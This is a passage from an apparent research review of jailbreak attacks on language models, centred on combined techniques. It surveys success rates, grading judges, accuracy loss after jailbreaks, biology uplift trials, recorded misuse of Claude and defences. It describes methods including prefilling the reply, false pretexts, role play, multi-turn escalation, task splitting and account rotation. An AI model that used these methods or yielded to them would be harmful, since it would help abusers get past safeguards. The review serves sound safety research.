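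The $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning. If at most three in 1,000 candidates work, an attacker has to test an average of at least 333 to find one. The figure is a minimum for the average cost of random search, and a lucky or skilled attacker could pay much less. On the weaker models, an expert who was not even aiming at a particular target found jailbreaks 12 to 26 times as often as random search did. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 bound for every case in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show which of them is the most secure.

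The bound also covers only fixed attacks. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because running an adaptive search for every attack and request would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed ones stop making progress, so the omission matters most for the two models that scored zero. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the institute's team had broken every frontier system it had tested, although some took hours. The zero scores are compatible with that record because they count only universal jailbreaks from a fixed list.

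### A model that needed no combination

FAR.AI had tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro two months earlier. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused every plain request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks, and each succeeded on at least 99.6% of requests overall.

One attack used a false pretext that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. Another, a false claim of authority, took 45 minutes to develop. The third placed text at the start of the model's own reply, so that the model appeared to have already approved the request, and took two and a half hours. Many companies' services don't let users write part of the reply, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can.

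The test did not compare single and combined attacks, and some of the three might themselves count as combinations on a finer list of techniques. But it shows that an attacker may have little to gain from combining techniques. One ready-made prompt got answers to all the requests tested, and an attacker who can choose the model has no need to search 100 million combinations on a stronger one. Timm and colleagues used this weakness themselves when they had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro write candidate requests for their test.

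Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A company that runs its own model can block a prompt once it becomes known, so a success rate measured on that model may soon be out of date. The three attacks will keep working on the downloaded copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Attacks that adapt over a conversation

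In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested the kind of attack that FAR.AI left out. They targeted 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single messages. In separate tests, they held 1,456 conversations across all the models, in which the attacker could change approach after each reply, for example by reframing a refused request, taking on a role or escalating gradually.

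In conversations, the success rate ranged from 7.89% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on cut Grok's rate to 43.47%. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite effect when they filled a model's reasoning with unrelated material, so the effect of reasoning may depend on whether the model uses it to judge the request.

Many models that resisted attacks in single messages were more vulnerable in conversations. The attack success rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro, from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are per attack, and conversations averaged 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher.

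Comparing the single-message and multi-turn tests can't establish that spreading an attack over several turns made it stronger. On Amazon's Nova Micro, success fell from 64.91% with single messages to 30.85% in conversation. An attacker with several turns can always begin with the best single message, so extra turns alone should not reduce success. The two tests must have differed in other ways, such as the requests they used or the quality of the attacks, and those differences could also have produced some of the increases on other models.

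The study offers little evidence on mixing techniques within a conversation, because Conley and Chang did not compare conversations that kept to one family of attacks with conversations that used several. They sorted the attacks into five main families, whose average success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role play. Success rates differed far more between models, by about 80 to 89 percentage points within each family.

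In July 2026, The Next Web reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article gives no separate success rate for biological weapons, though readers could easily mistake the headline's figure of up to 88% for one. Its range of 8% to 88% across 15 models matches the figures that Conley and Chang had published in May for a mixture of harms. Their results ranged by subject from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the rate for biological weapons.

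Still, even a few successes in biology would be notable, because FAR.AI's fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak in that domain on any of the four flagship models. The two findings can both be true because Cisco's team could adapt to each reply, tested a different set of models, and needed only some answers, whereas FAR.AI required success on 54 of 72 requests.

### Models released since July

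Gray Swan, a security company, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models released since FAR.AI's test. It reports how often jailbreaks get models to help with chemical and biological weapons, using both single messages and conversations. In the November 2026 results, an attempt on Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of success for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. An attempt on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance for chemical weapons.

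If each attempt had the same independent 5.7% chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. With a 1.4% chance per attempt, they would do so 51% of the time. In practice, the success rate varies between attacks and requests, and a company may suspend the account long before the fiftieth attempt.

These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's measure. An average of 1.4% could mean that every attack works occasionally, in which case the model has no universal jailbreak. It could also mean that one attack in 70 works every time and the others never do, so an attacker who found that one would have reliable access.

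## Human red-teaming and recorded misuse

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance which techniques to test. People who choose their own attacks use what they already know, try something else when a message fails and stop once they have an answer. The evidence on this comes from tests with students and paid experts, and from company reports on real misuse. Combined attacks are common in this evidence, but it is rarely clear whether they worked because techniques were combined.

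### A classroom challenge in Italian

Giarrusso and colleagues gave the students who attacked Minerva-7B a goal for each task and let them choose the method. The students wrote mostly in Italian. Three of the nine tasks were to make the model show gender bias, show ethnic bias and violate someone's privacy. Another three were to make it give physically harmful information, give otherwise harmful information and make things up. In the last three, students attacked the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) by trying to make the model break an arbitrary rule, reveal a hidden word and reveal parts of the instructions.

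The researchers labelled each conversation by hand with every technique it contained, so a conversation can count towards several rows of the table. Of the 1,364 conversations, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

| Family of technique | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted context and gradual escalation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Role play, fiction and harmless-looking settings | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
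| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Disguise | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Ready-made triggers found by automated search | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Jailbreak techniques seem to have helped, since conversations that used at least one succeeded 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% for plain requests. The ranking of the seven main families of techniques is much less certain. The gap between the highest and lowest success rates, 17.2% and 9.4%, would just reach statistical significance if it were the only comparison. But seven families make 21 pairs, and the widest of 21 gaps will often look significant by chance. The conversations also came from only 48 students, so they are not independent of one another.

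One unusually easy task distorts the ranking further. Students got the model to break the arbitrary rule in 48% of their attempts. If attacks succeeded 48% of the time on that task and 10% of the time elsewhere, whatever the technique, then a technique with a quarter of its attempts on the easy task would score 19.5%, while one never used there would score 10%. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst families in the table.

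The system-prompt tasks also supplied about half of the successes. When Giarrusso and colleagues set these tasks aside for a later test of a detector, 91 successful conversations remained, so the other 94 were attacks on the system prompt. Those 94 show that a small model failed to follow its developer's instructions, but they provide little evidence about how well it refuses harmful requests.

### Did the students' combinations help?

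Most of the conversations had several technique labels. Role play was the most common technique in combinations, appearing 331 times, and in 240 of those cases the student asked the model to play another AI. The next most common were telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions (244) and giving the request a harmless-looking setting (240).

The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in six of 20 conversations (30%). Students did about as well with gradual escalation alone, which succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%), and with short trigger phrases alone, which succeeded in 12 of 41 (29%). The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the pair runs from about 15% to 52%, so the pair could be considerably better or worse than either technique alone. Its 30% may also be partly due to luck, because it was the best of many pairs.

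Both techniques in the pair came from the conflicting-goals family. One of them succeeded in 6 of the 20 combined attacks that also used the other (30%) and in 13 of the 41 that did not (32%), so the second technique made no visible difference.

A rougher check on all the combinations in the table gives no sign that attacks drawing on more families worked better. Leaving out the plain requests and the ready-made triggers, successful conversations contained an average of 1.87 families and failed ones 1.91. This calculation assumes that the researchers gave the ready-made triggers no other family label. It also counts two techniques from one family only once, so it would miss any benefit from same-family pairs like the best one.

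It also doesn't show that combining was useless, because people often add a technique after a failure. Suppose one technique works on 40 of a student's 100 requests. The student then adds a second technique for the 60 that failed, and the combination works on 15. In the records, the single technique would have a success rate of 40% and the combination 25%, even though the combination got 15 more answers. Some of those 15 might have come from simply asking again.

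The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't distinguish a combined attack from techniques tried in turn. If a student tried role play, got a refusal and then succeeded with a false pretext, the conversation would get both labels. Choosing labels also takes judgement. Given the same list of techniques, GPT-5 identified on average only about a quarter of the families that the researchers had assigned to successful conversations.

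The clearest success for a ready-made combination was the "Do Anything Now" family of prompts, which circulated widely online and mixes fiction with conflicting goals. It worked in seven of 22 conversations (31.8%), far above the rate for plain requests. The students never used it on the easy task, so that task can't explain the high rate. But the comparison is only with plain requests, so it doesn't show whether the fiction or the conflicting goals alone would have been enough.

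### Experts against automated attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used professional red-teamers, who may resemble skilled attackers more closely than students with two hours and a small Italian model. The red-teamers worked with the data company Scale AI, and most had tested at least three leading language models before release. Using only a chat window, they tried to get versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences to answer 240 harmful requests. Up to three people could work on each request, with 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes.

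The researchers ran six automated attacks on the same requests. In the middle column of the table, a request counts as answered if any of the six succeeded, so the column is a baseline for trying the attacks one after another.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

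Trying all six automated attacks separately on DeRTa gave nearly twice the success rate of the best one alone. On the other two defences, trying all six added only about three or four percentage points, because the automated attacks rarely worked. The human red-teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 points higher than that of all six attacks together on every defence.

The red-teamers also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against a fourth defence, Cygnet, whose developers had reported no successful automated attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the developers used a different set-up. Still, Cygnet had looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but proved weaker against human ones, so a developer who ranked defences by automated tests alone could have chosen the wrong one.

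It is unclear how much of the human advantage came from skill. The automated attacks used a single message, while 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one turn. The red-teamers could send unlimited messages within their half-hour, and several people could attempt the same request. However, some of the automated attacks had the advantage of using the model's internal workings. Li and colleagues point out that human testing costs orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost could give a different result.

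The study can't show how often the experts combined techniques, because each red-teamer recorded only the dominant tactic in a successful attack, even if the attack used several. The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, which average 5.4 prompts each, along with the red-teamers' comments on their choices. Someone could label every technique in these conversations, but the data would still leave out the combinations that failed.

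Li and colleagues also tested a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge by a method called unlearning. The red-teamers, who had no technical experience in biosecurity, found questions about this knowledge too hard to finish in the half-hour limit, so the researchers removed the limit and let them choose their questions. After a total of 240 hours, they had recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks together. Skill at manipulating a model was evidently not enough to recover the answers quickly, and the researchers suggest that attackers may also need expertise in the subject.

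Automated methods have improved since 2024. The Cisco tests described earlier used attacks that adapted to each reply over a conversation. None of the six programs in the Scale AI study did this, so the old gap between people and programs is a poor guide to the present one. An expert's choices still beat random selection in FAR.AI's 2026 test, but the expert chose fixed attacks from a list rather than talking to a model, and the test included no adaptive program for comparison.

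### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of combined techniques in real misuse. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

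The attackers combined a false professional identity with splitting attacks into small tasks. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also gave separate copies of Claude technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps.

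Anthropic classifies the user's false identity as role play. It would count as persuasion on Damianakis and Psounis's list, because the user, not the model, took on the role. Another reader of the same logs could therefore record a different combination.

The two techniques plausibly support each other. Security testers scan networks and try stolen passwords with the owner's permission, so claiming to be a tester gives an innocent reason for tasks that might otherwise look suspicious. Dividing the work hides evidence that would contradict the claim, such as the full list of targets or what happens to the stolen data.

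That reasoning does not show that the attackers needed both techniques. Anthropic describes the false identity as the key to getting Claude to take part, which suggests that it mattered most, but the report gives no success rate for either technique alone and no count of refused requests. It is also unclear how many of the individual tasks Claude would have refused without any deception. If Claude normally performs a task for legitimate testers, dividing the work may have avoided refusal training rather than overcome it.

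The combination kept Claude working long enough to launch the campaign, but Anthropic says that the sustained pattern of activity eventually triggered detection. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

The catalogue of hacking methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, does not independently confirm the account. Its entry on the campaign also describes the use of small tasks and false personas, but appears to restate what Anthropic had published.

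### Rewording requests after a refusal

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several attackers who responded to a refusal by changing the request. One was helping to run a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic and used Claude to score the work of local journalists partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the user gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. Claude later refused to name real people as militants in a way meant to make security forces target them. The user then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

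The second case involved a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude refused some of the work, including a document it had identified as political defamation. The user negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. The platform was presented publicly as a defence against disinformation. That would make a convincing pretext, but Anthropic does not say that the user used it to persuade Claude.

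These users used refusals to decide what to change, much as an adaptive search does. Anthropic describes the changes only in general terms and does not report how often they worked, so it is unclear from these cases whether a new label was enough on its own or depended on the surrounding story.

Other users in the report apparently did not need a jailbreak. A user in Kenya had Claude write batches of 50 political posts and make them look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. Anthropic mentions no refusal and no attempt to get around one. The same user used the same method for shop advertising. Requests for short, natural-sounding posts are ordinary in marketing, and the harm came from how the user intended to publish them.

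In real misuse, what looks like a familiar jailbreak technique may have another purpose. In an operation that tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, the user asked Claude to play an Arabic-speaking expert and check messages for dialect and military terms. Anthropic presents this as quality control, but someone counting techniques in the logs could easily label it role play and conclude that it helped get past a safeguard.

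Some attackers also reduced the consequences of a failed attempt. One person producing false news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A hacker who targeted European political parties spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, mixing the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. These methods don't change the model's answer, but losing one account matters less to someone with 29, so trying simple techniques in turn may be good enough.

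In these cases, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its outputs. The cases therefore provide little evidence of whether the same rewording would work on those models.

### What company records leave out

Anthropic says it chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. The larger set of records in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is also selective. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, all chosen because they had enough detail to classify, so brief or poorly understood misuse is missing. The 482 techniques counted in the paper are ways of attacking computer systems, such as stealing passwords, not ways of jailbreaking a model,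 so the total isn't evidence of how many jailbreak techniques criminals combine.

The share of these accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Changes in detection would also affect any count of combined jailbreaks taken from banned accounts.

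Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model and 300 of them use combined attacks. If the company catches 10% of those 300 and 30% of the others, it will ban 30 people who combined techniques and 210 who didn't, and combined attacks will make up 12.5% of its cases. If the detection rates are reversed, perhaps because elaborate prompts attract attention, the share will be 56%. The true share is 30% either way, and the company can't correct for the difference without knowing how many people it missed.

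A company also cannot see misuse outside its own services. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude, although it expects attackers to use other leading models in similar ways. Nobody keeps central records of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

Even a complete list of successful attacks would not show that combining techniques made them succeed. If 80% of all attempts use several techniques, and these attempts succeed as often as the rest, 80% of the successes will involve several techniques. Calculating a success rate requires counting the failed attempts too, but threat reports describe only the successes and a few notable refusals.

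Companies hold some of the missing data. They could collect refused requests from the logs of banned accounts and see what each user tried next: the same words again, a new pretext, a disguise or several changes together. They could then report how often each kind of change got an answer. This would not be a controlled experiment, because users chose which requests to retry. A company could get closer to one by replaying the refused requests on the same model in a closed test, adding each change separately and then together.

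## What jailbroken models produce and how it is graded

A successful jailbreak may produce an abusive message, a plan for fraud or technical detail about a weapon. The answer may also be wrong or too vague to use. Any success rate therefore depends on what researchers asked for and how good an answer had to be to count as a success.

### What the tests ask for

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared five companies' usage policies and picked six categories of content that all five prohibit: illegal goods and services (including weapon-making), non-violent crime (including fraud, malware and hacking), hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content (including stalking and invasion of privacy). Their test set, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests, with at least 50 in each category.

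Other sets cover fewer subjects in more depth. FinProof, which Addagada used for the financial-crime requests, covers six kinds of banking abuse, including money laundering, fraud and sanctions evasion. The cyberattack requests that Timm and colleagues used include malware, network intrusion and the theft of passwords and data. None of these sets has a separate category for private data, although the students who attacked Minerva-7B had a task devoted to it.

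Some requests in older sets are poor tests of a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set written by a language model, ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that happens to work on that subject scores almost five percentage points higher. Another set includes a request about cannabis edibles, which GPT-4 discusses without a jailbreak. A third includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which should not be in a model's training data.

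Success on a mild request is also weak evidence of success on a severe one. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that researchers could publish the replies safely. A perfect score on one of them shows that a jailbreak can save someone about an hour of searching. Companies guard the most dangerous subjects more heavily, as the results for biological weapons showed, so a jailbreak that works on fraud may fail on them. The model may also not know the answer to a severe request, or may make a mistake that an amateur can't detect, whereas almost any model can write an abusive message. Even Timm and colleagues left out extreme worst-case scenarios, partly because safeguards may recognise those more easily.

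### From a reply to a useful answer

A reply has to meet several conditions before it helps an attacker, and most grading methods check only some of them.

| Condition | What it requires | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Not refused | The model does not decline | Search the reply for refusal phrases |
| On topic | The reply addresses the request | Have a person or model label it |
| Specific and usable | It contains enough detail to act on | Score it against a rubric |
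| Correct | The details are right | Use questions with known answers |
| Of real help | People achieve more with it than without it | Run a controlled trial |

Searching replies for refusal phrases takes little effort but can greatly overstate an attack's success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, researchers translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, sent them to three models and translated the replies back. Phrase search counted the attack as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that scored the replies by StrongREJECT's criteria counted only four successes (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of one model's replies, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

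Hand labels like those of Wei and colleagues can catch such replies, but they don't measure the quality of the answers that remain.

Grading by usefulness goes back to StrongREJECT. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

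where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A reply that never refuses but offers nothing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges' scores for 1,361 replies with the median score from five people. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase search scored replies 0.48 too high on average, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 too high. For jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase search had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT, so anyone who used phrase search to choose techniques for a combination would have tended to choose less effective ones.

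Judges differ in which attacks they rate as more successful, as well as in how strict they are. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a classifier trained on human preferences gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, compared with 2.7% under StrongREJECT's criteria. For an attack based on nested fiction, the classifier found no successes, while StrongREJECT's criteria gave 37.3%. No single correction could convert one judge's results into the other's.

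StrongREJECT can give a wrong answer a high score because it rates how convincing the answer is, not whether it is correct. Its instructions also tell the judge to give the higher score when in doubt. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data to make open-weight models safer, replaced the question about convincingness with one about correctness. The lowest rating means that someone following the answer would almost certainly fail. But the judge is still a language model, and it can detect a mistake only if it has the relevant knowledge.

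### How judge errors change a success rate

The judge that Timm and colleagues used checks whether a reply is specific and usable, but not whether it is correct. It scores each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contains. A reply counts as a success if it scores at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 for details. The researchers drew the expected details from replies by a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so those details may include that model's mistakes.

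To test the judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. The judge agreed with them on 89.0%. It wrongly classed 8 of the 354 non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 jailbreaks (23.6%). The labellers were not weapons specialists, so, like the judge, they checked whether an answer was detailed enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct.

These figures include a second, blind review of the 84 replies on which the judge and the labeller had disagreed. Agreement was 86.0% before the review. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise agreement but not lower it, so 89.0% may be slightly too high.

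If t is an attack's true success rate, a judge with these error rates will report about

t × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − t) × 0.023.

The same judge understates the success rates of strong attacks and overstates those of very weak ones. If an attack succeeds on 40% of requests, its measured rate will be 32%, made up of 30.6% from successes the judge detects and 1.4% from failures it wrongly counts as successes. If an attack succeeds on only 1%, the same sum is 0.8% + 2.3%, or about 3%, and three-quarters of the apparent successes will be false.

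The errors matter most near a cut-off, such as the 75% required for a universal jailbreak. By the formula, an attack needs a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average. In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks and counted no failed attempts as jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and usually fall below the cut-off.

Judge error may therefore partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on the four flagship models. The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, though, because ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 reached 75% in biology. The strongest attacks may produce more detailed answers, which the judge is less likely to miss.

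False passes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never truly answers a request, but each reply has an independent 2.3% chance of a false pass. Fifty attempts will then produce at least one apparent success 69% of the time.

If the judge has the same error rates for a combination and its best single technique, the measured gain from combining is smaller than the true gain. A true gain of ten percentage points would appear as 7.4. Different error rates could hide the gain or reverse it, for instance if the second technique changes the format of the replies and the judge misses more of them.

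### The jailbreak tax

A detailed answer may still be worse than the model could have given without a jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Grading answers to harmful requests takes rare expertise, so they used biology and maths questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on the subject. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's existing training made it refuse. A control version of the same problems mentioned things like unicorns instead.

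The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

(A₀ − A₁) / A₀,

where A₀ is its accuracy without the added refusals or the jailbreak, and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken. A model that falls from 94% to 7.5% has paid a tax of 92%.

That was the largest loss among the eight jailbreaks tested, and it occurred on maths. Attacks in which another model kept rewriting the prompt caused the largest losses, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance caused little loss. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, yet losses on that model reached 26%. An attack's success rate did not predict the size of the loss, and larger Llama models lost about as much as smaller ones.

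*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports a different pattern for Claude models. Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. The questions were harmless, so the results reflect the models' ability to answer rather than their willingness. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

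Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to reason for as long as possible. Most of that loss came from one test on DNA cloning, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four tests, it lost an average of about three percentage points. An attacker cares more about the remaining accuracy than about the loss, and on all five tests the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

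The choice of attacks may explain why the two studies disagree. Most of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models decode more reliably. In a sample of transcripts from three Claude models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79). The rewriting attacks that did the most damage to Llama require no decoding, so a more capable model may have had less of an advantage. Neither study ran its full set of attacks on the other's models.

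### Does adding techniques raise the tax?

The evidence on how combining techniques affects accuracy is indirect, because the Anthropic researchers did not compare jailbreaks by the number of techniques. They measured a jailbreak's complexity by how much text it adds to the prompt. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and the pattern held separately for ciphers and for other attacks. Extra techniques usually add text, so combined attacks probably reduce accuracy more on average, although one elaborate cipher can add more text than several short pretexts. One attack found by automated search reduced the strongest model's accuracy by only 2%, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

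The fall in success outside English that Addagada found may partly reflect such a loss of accuracy. Researchers could test this directly, easily and safely by applying each technique, alone and together, to harmless questions. If two techniques each reduced accuracy by 10% and did not affect each other, the pair would keep 81% of the original accuracy (0.9 × 0.9). A larger loss would show that they interfere with each other.

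Jailbreaks may reduce performance more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. In a preliminary test, the Anthropic researchers gave biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that they had built to help with any request. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%, and nine jailbreaks cut it by an average of 40%, to about 35%. Five of the nine required the agent to work in cipher throughout, but it often went back to plain text, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much performance a skilled attacker would lose.

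### From a harmful answer to real-world help

The text itself is often all an attacker needs for abuse or disinformation, but making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, even when the model's answer is correct.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much models help with laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 77 had access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants faced fewer obstacles than someone using a jailbreak on a commercial product.

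Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished.

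The models' wrong answers limited how much they helped participants. In one task, models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Computer-based tests had suggested a larger benefit. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done at a computer. A jailbreak judge likewise grades only text, so a high score can't show that the person asking could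 carry out the work.

The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones it tested. The newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, so the trial's modest benefit is not a reliable estimate of how much these models would help.

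## Tests of defences against combined attacks

In 2023, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but their strongest combined attacks still got answers to most requests. A defence against one ingredient can also leave a combined attack mostly effective. In the role-play experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, removing the persona from the full prompt only cut the rate of harmful answers from 80.2% to 65.8%. A safeguard that cancelled only the effect of personas would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of the harmful answers.

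### Training the model

Developers can include combined attacks in safety training data. In 2024, the WildTeaming project released its recombined attacks for this purpose, along with harmless requests written in the style of an attack, so that models would not learn to refuse everything that looked unusual. Developers hope that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills that older ones used. If so, a model trained on enough mixtures of a few dozen skills should also refuse mixtures it has never seen, and the large number of possible combinations would matter much less. A technique that uses none of those skills could still get through.

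Ordinary refusal training was still weak against combinations in early 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined jailbreak techniques into attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers*. With no safeguard except its own training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to block 86% of the attempts. The researchers had removed prompts that got no harmful answer even from a model without refusal training, so their test contained few of the garbled combinations that Bugnot and colleagues found. The 86% figure therefore applies to well-formed combinations rather than typical ones.

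Timm and colleagues recommend two kinds of training that don't depend on a list of jailbreak techniques. Instruction hierarchy training teaches the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't switch off safety rules, redefine the model's role or forbid it to refuse. Deliberative alignment teaches the model to reason about conflicts between instructions before it acts.

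An instruction hierarchy works best against the parts of an attack that give instructions. A user who falsely claims to be a pharmacist doesn't contradict anything the developer said, so the hierarchy doesn't apply. The combined attack by Shida and colleagues worked on gpt-oss-20b despite both kinds of training. Nobody ran the attack on a copy of the model without that training, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless.

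Reasoning before each answer also takes time and computing power, even when the request is harmless. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, because it gives them more opportunity to notice a manipulative prompt. But Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker can also exploit long reasoning.

### Detecting an attack in the prompt

A detector can look for signs of manipulation instead of a harmful subject. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations from their student challenge and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 60 (65.9%). When the researchers added their list of techniques to its instructions, it recognised 71 (78.0%), gaining 13 detections and losing two. If the list had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

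The test can't show whether the detector would be usable, because all 91 conversations were jailbreaks. A detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. The list of techniques may have helped GPT-5 recognise attacks, or it may only have made the model more likely to call any conversation an attack. Honest users also mention their profession, ask for stories and set up role play. A fair test would include their conversations and count the false alarms.

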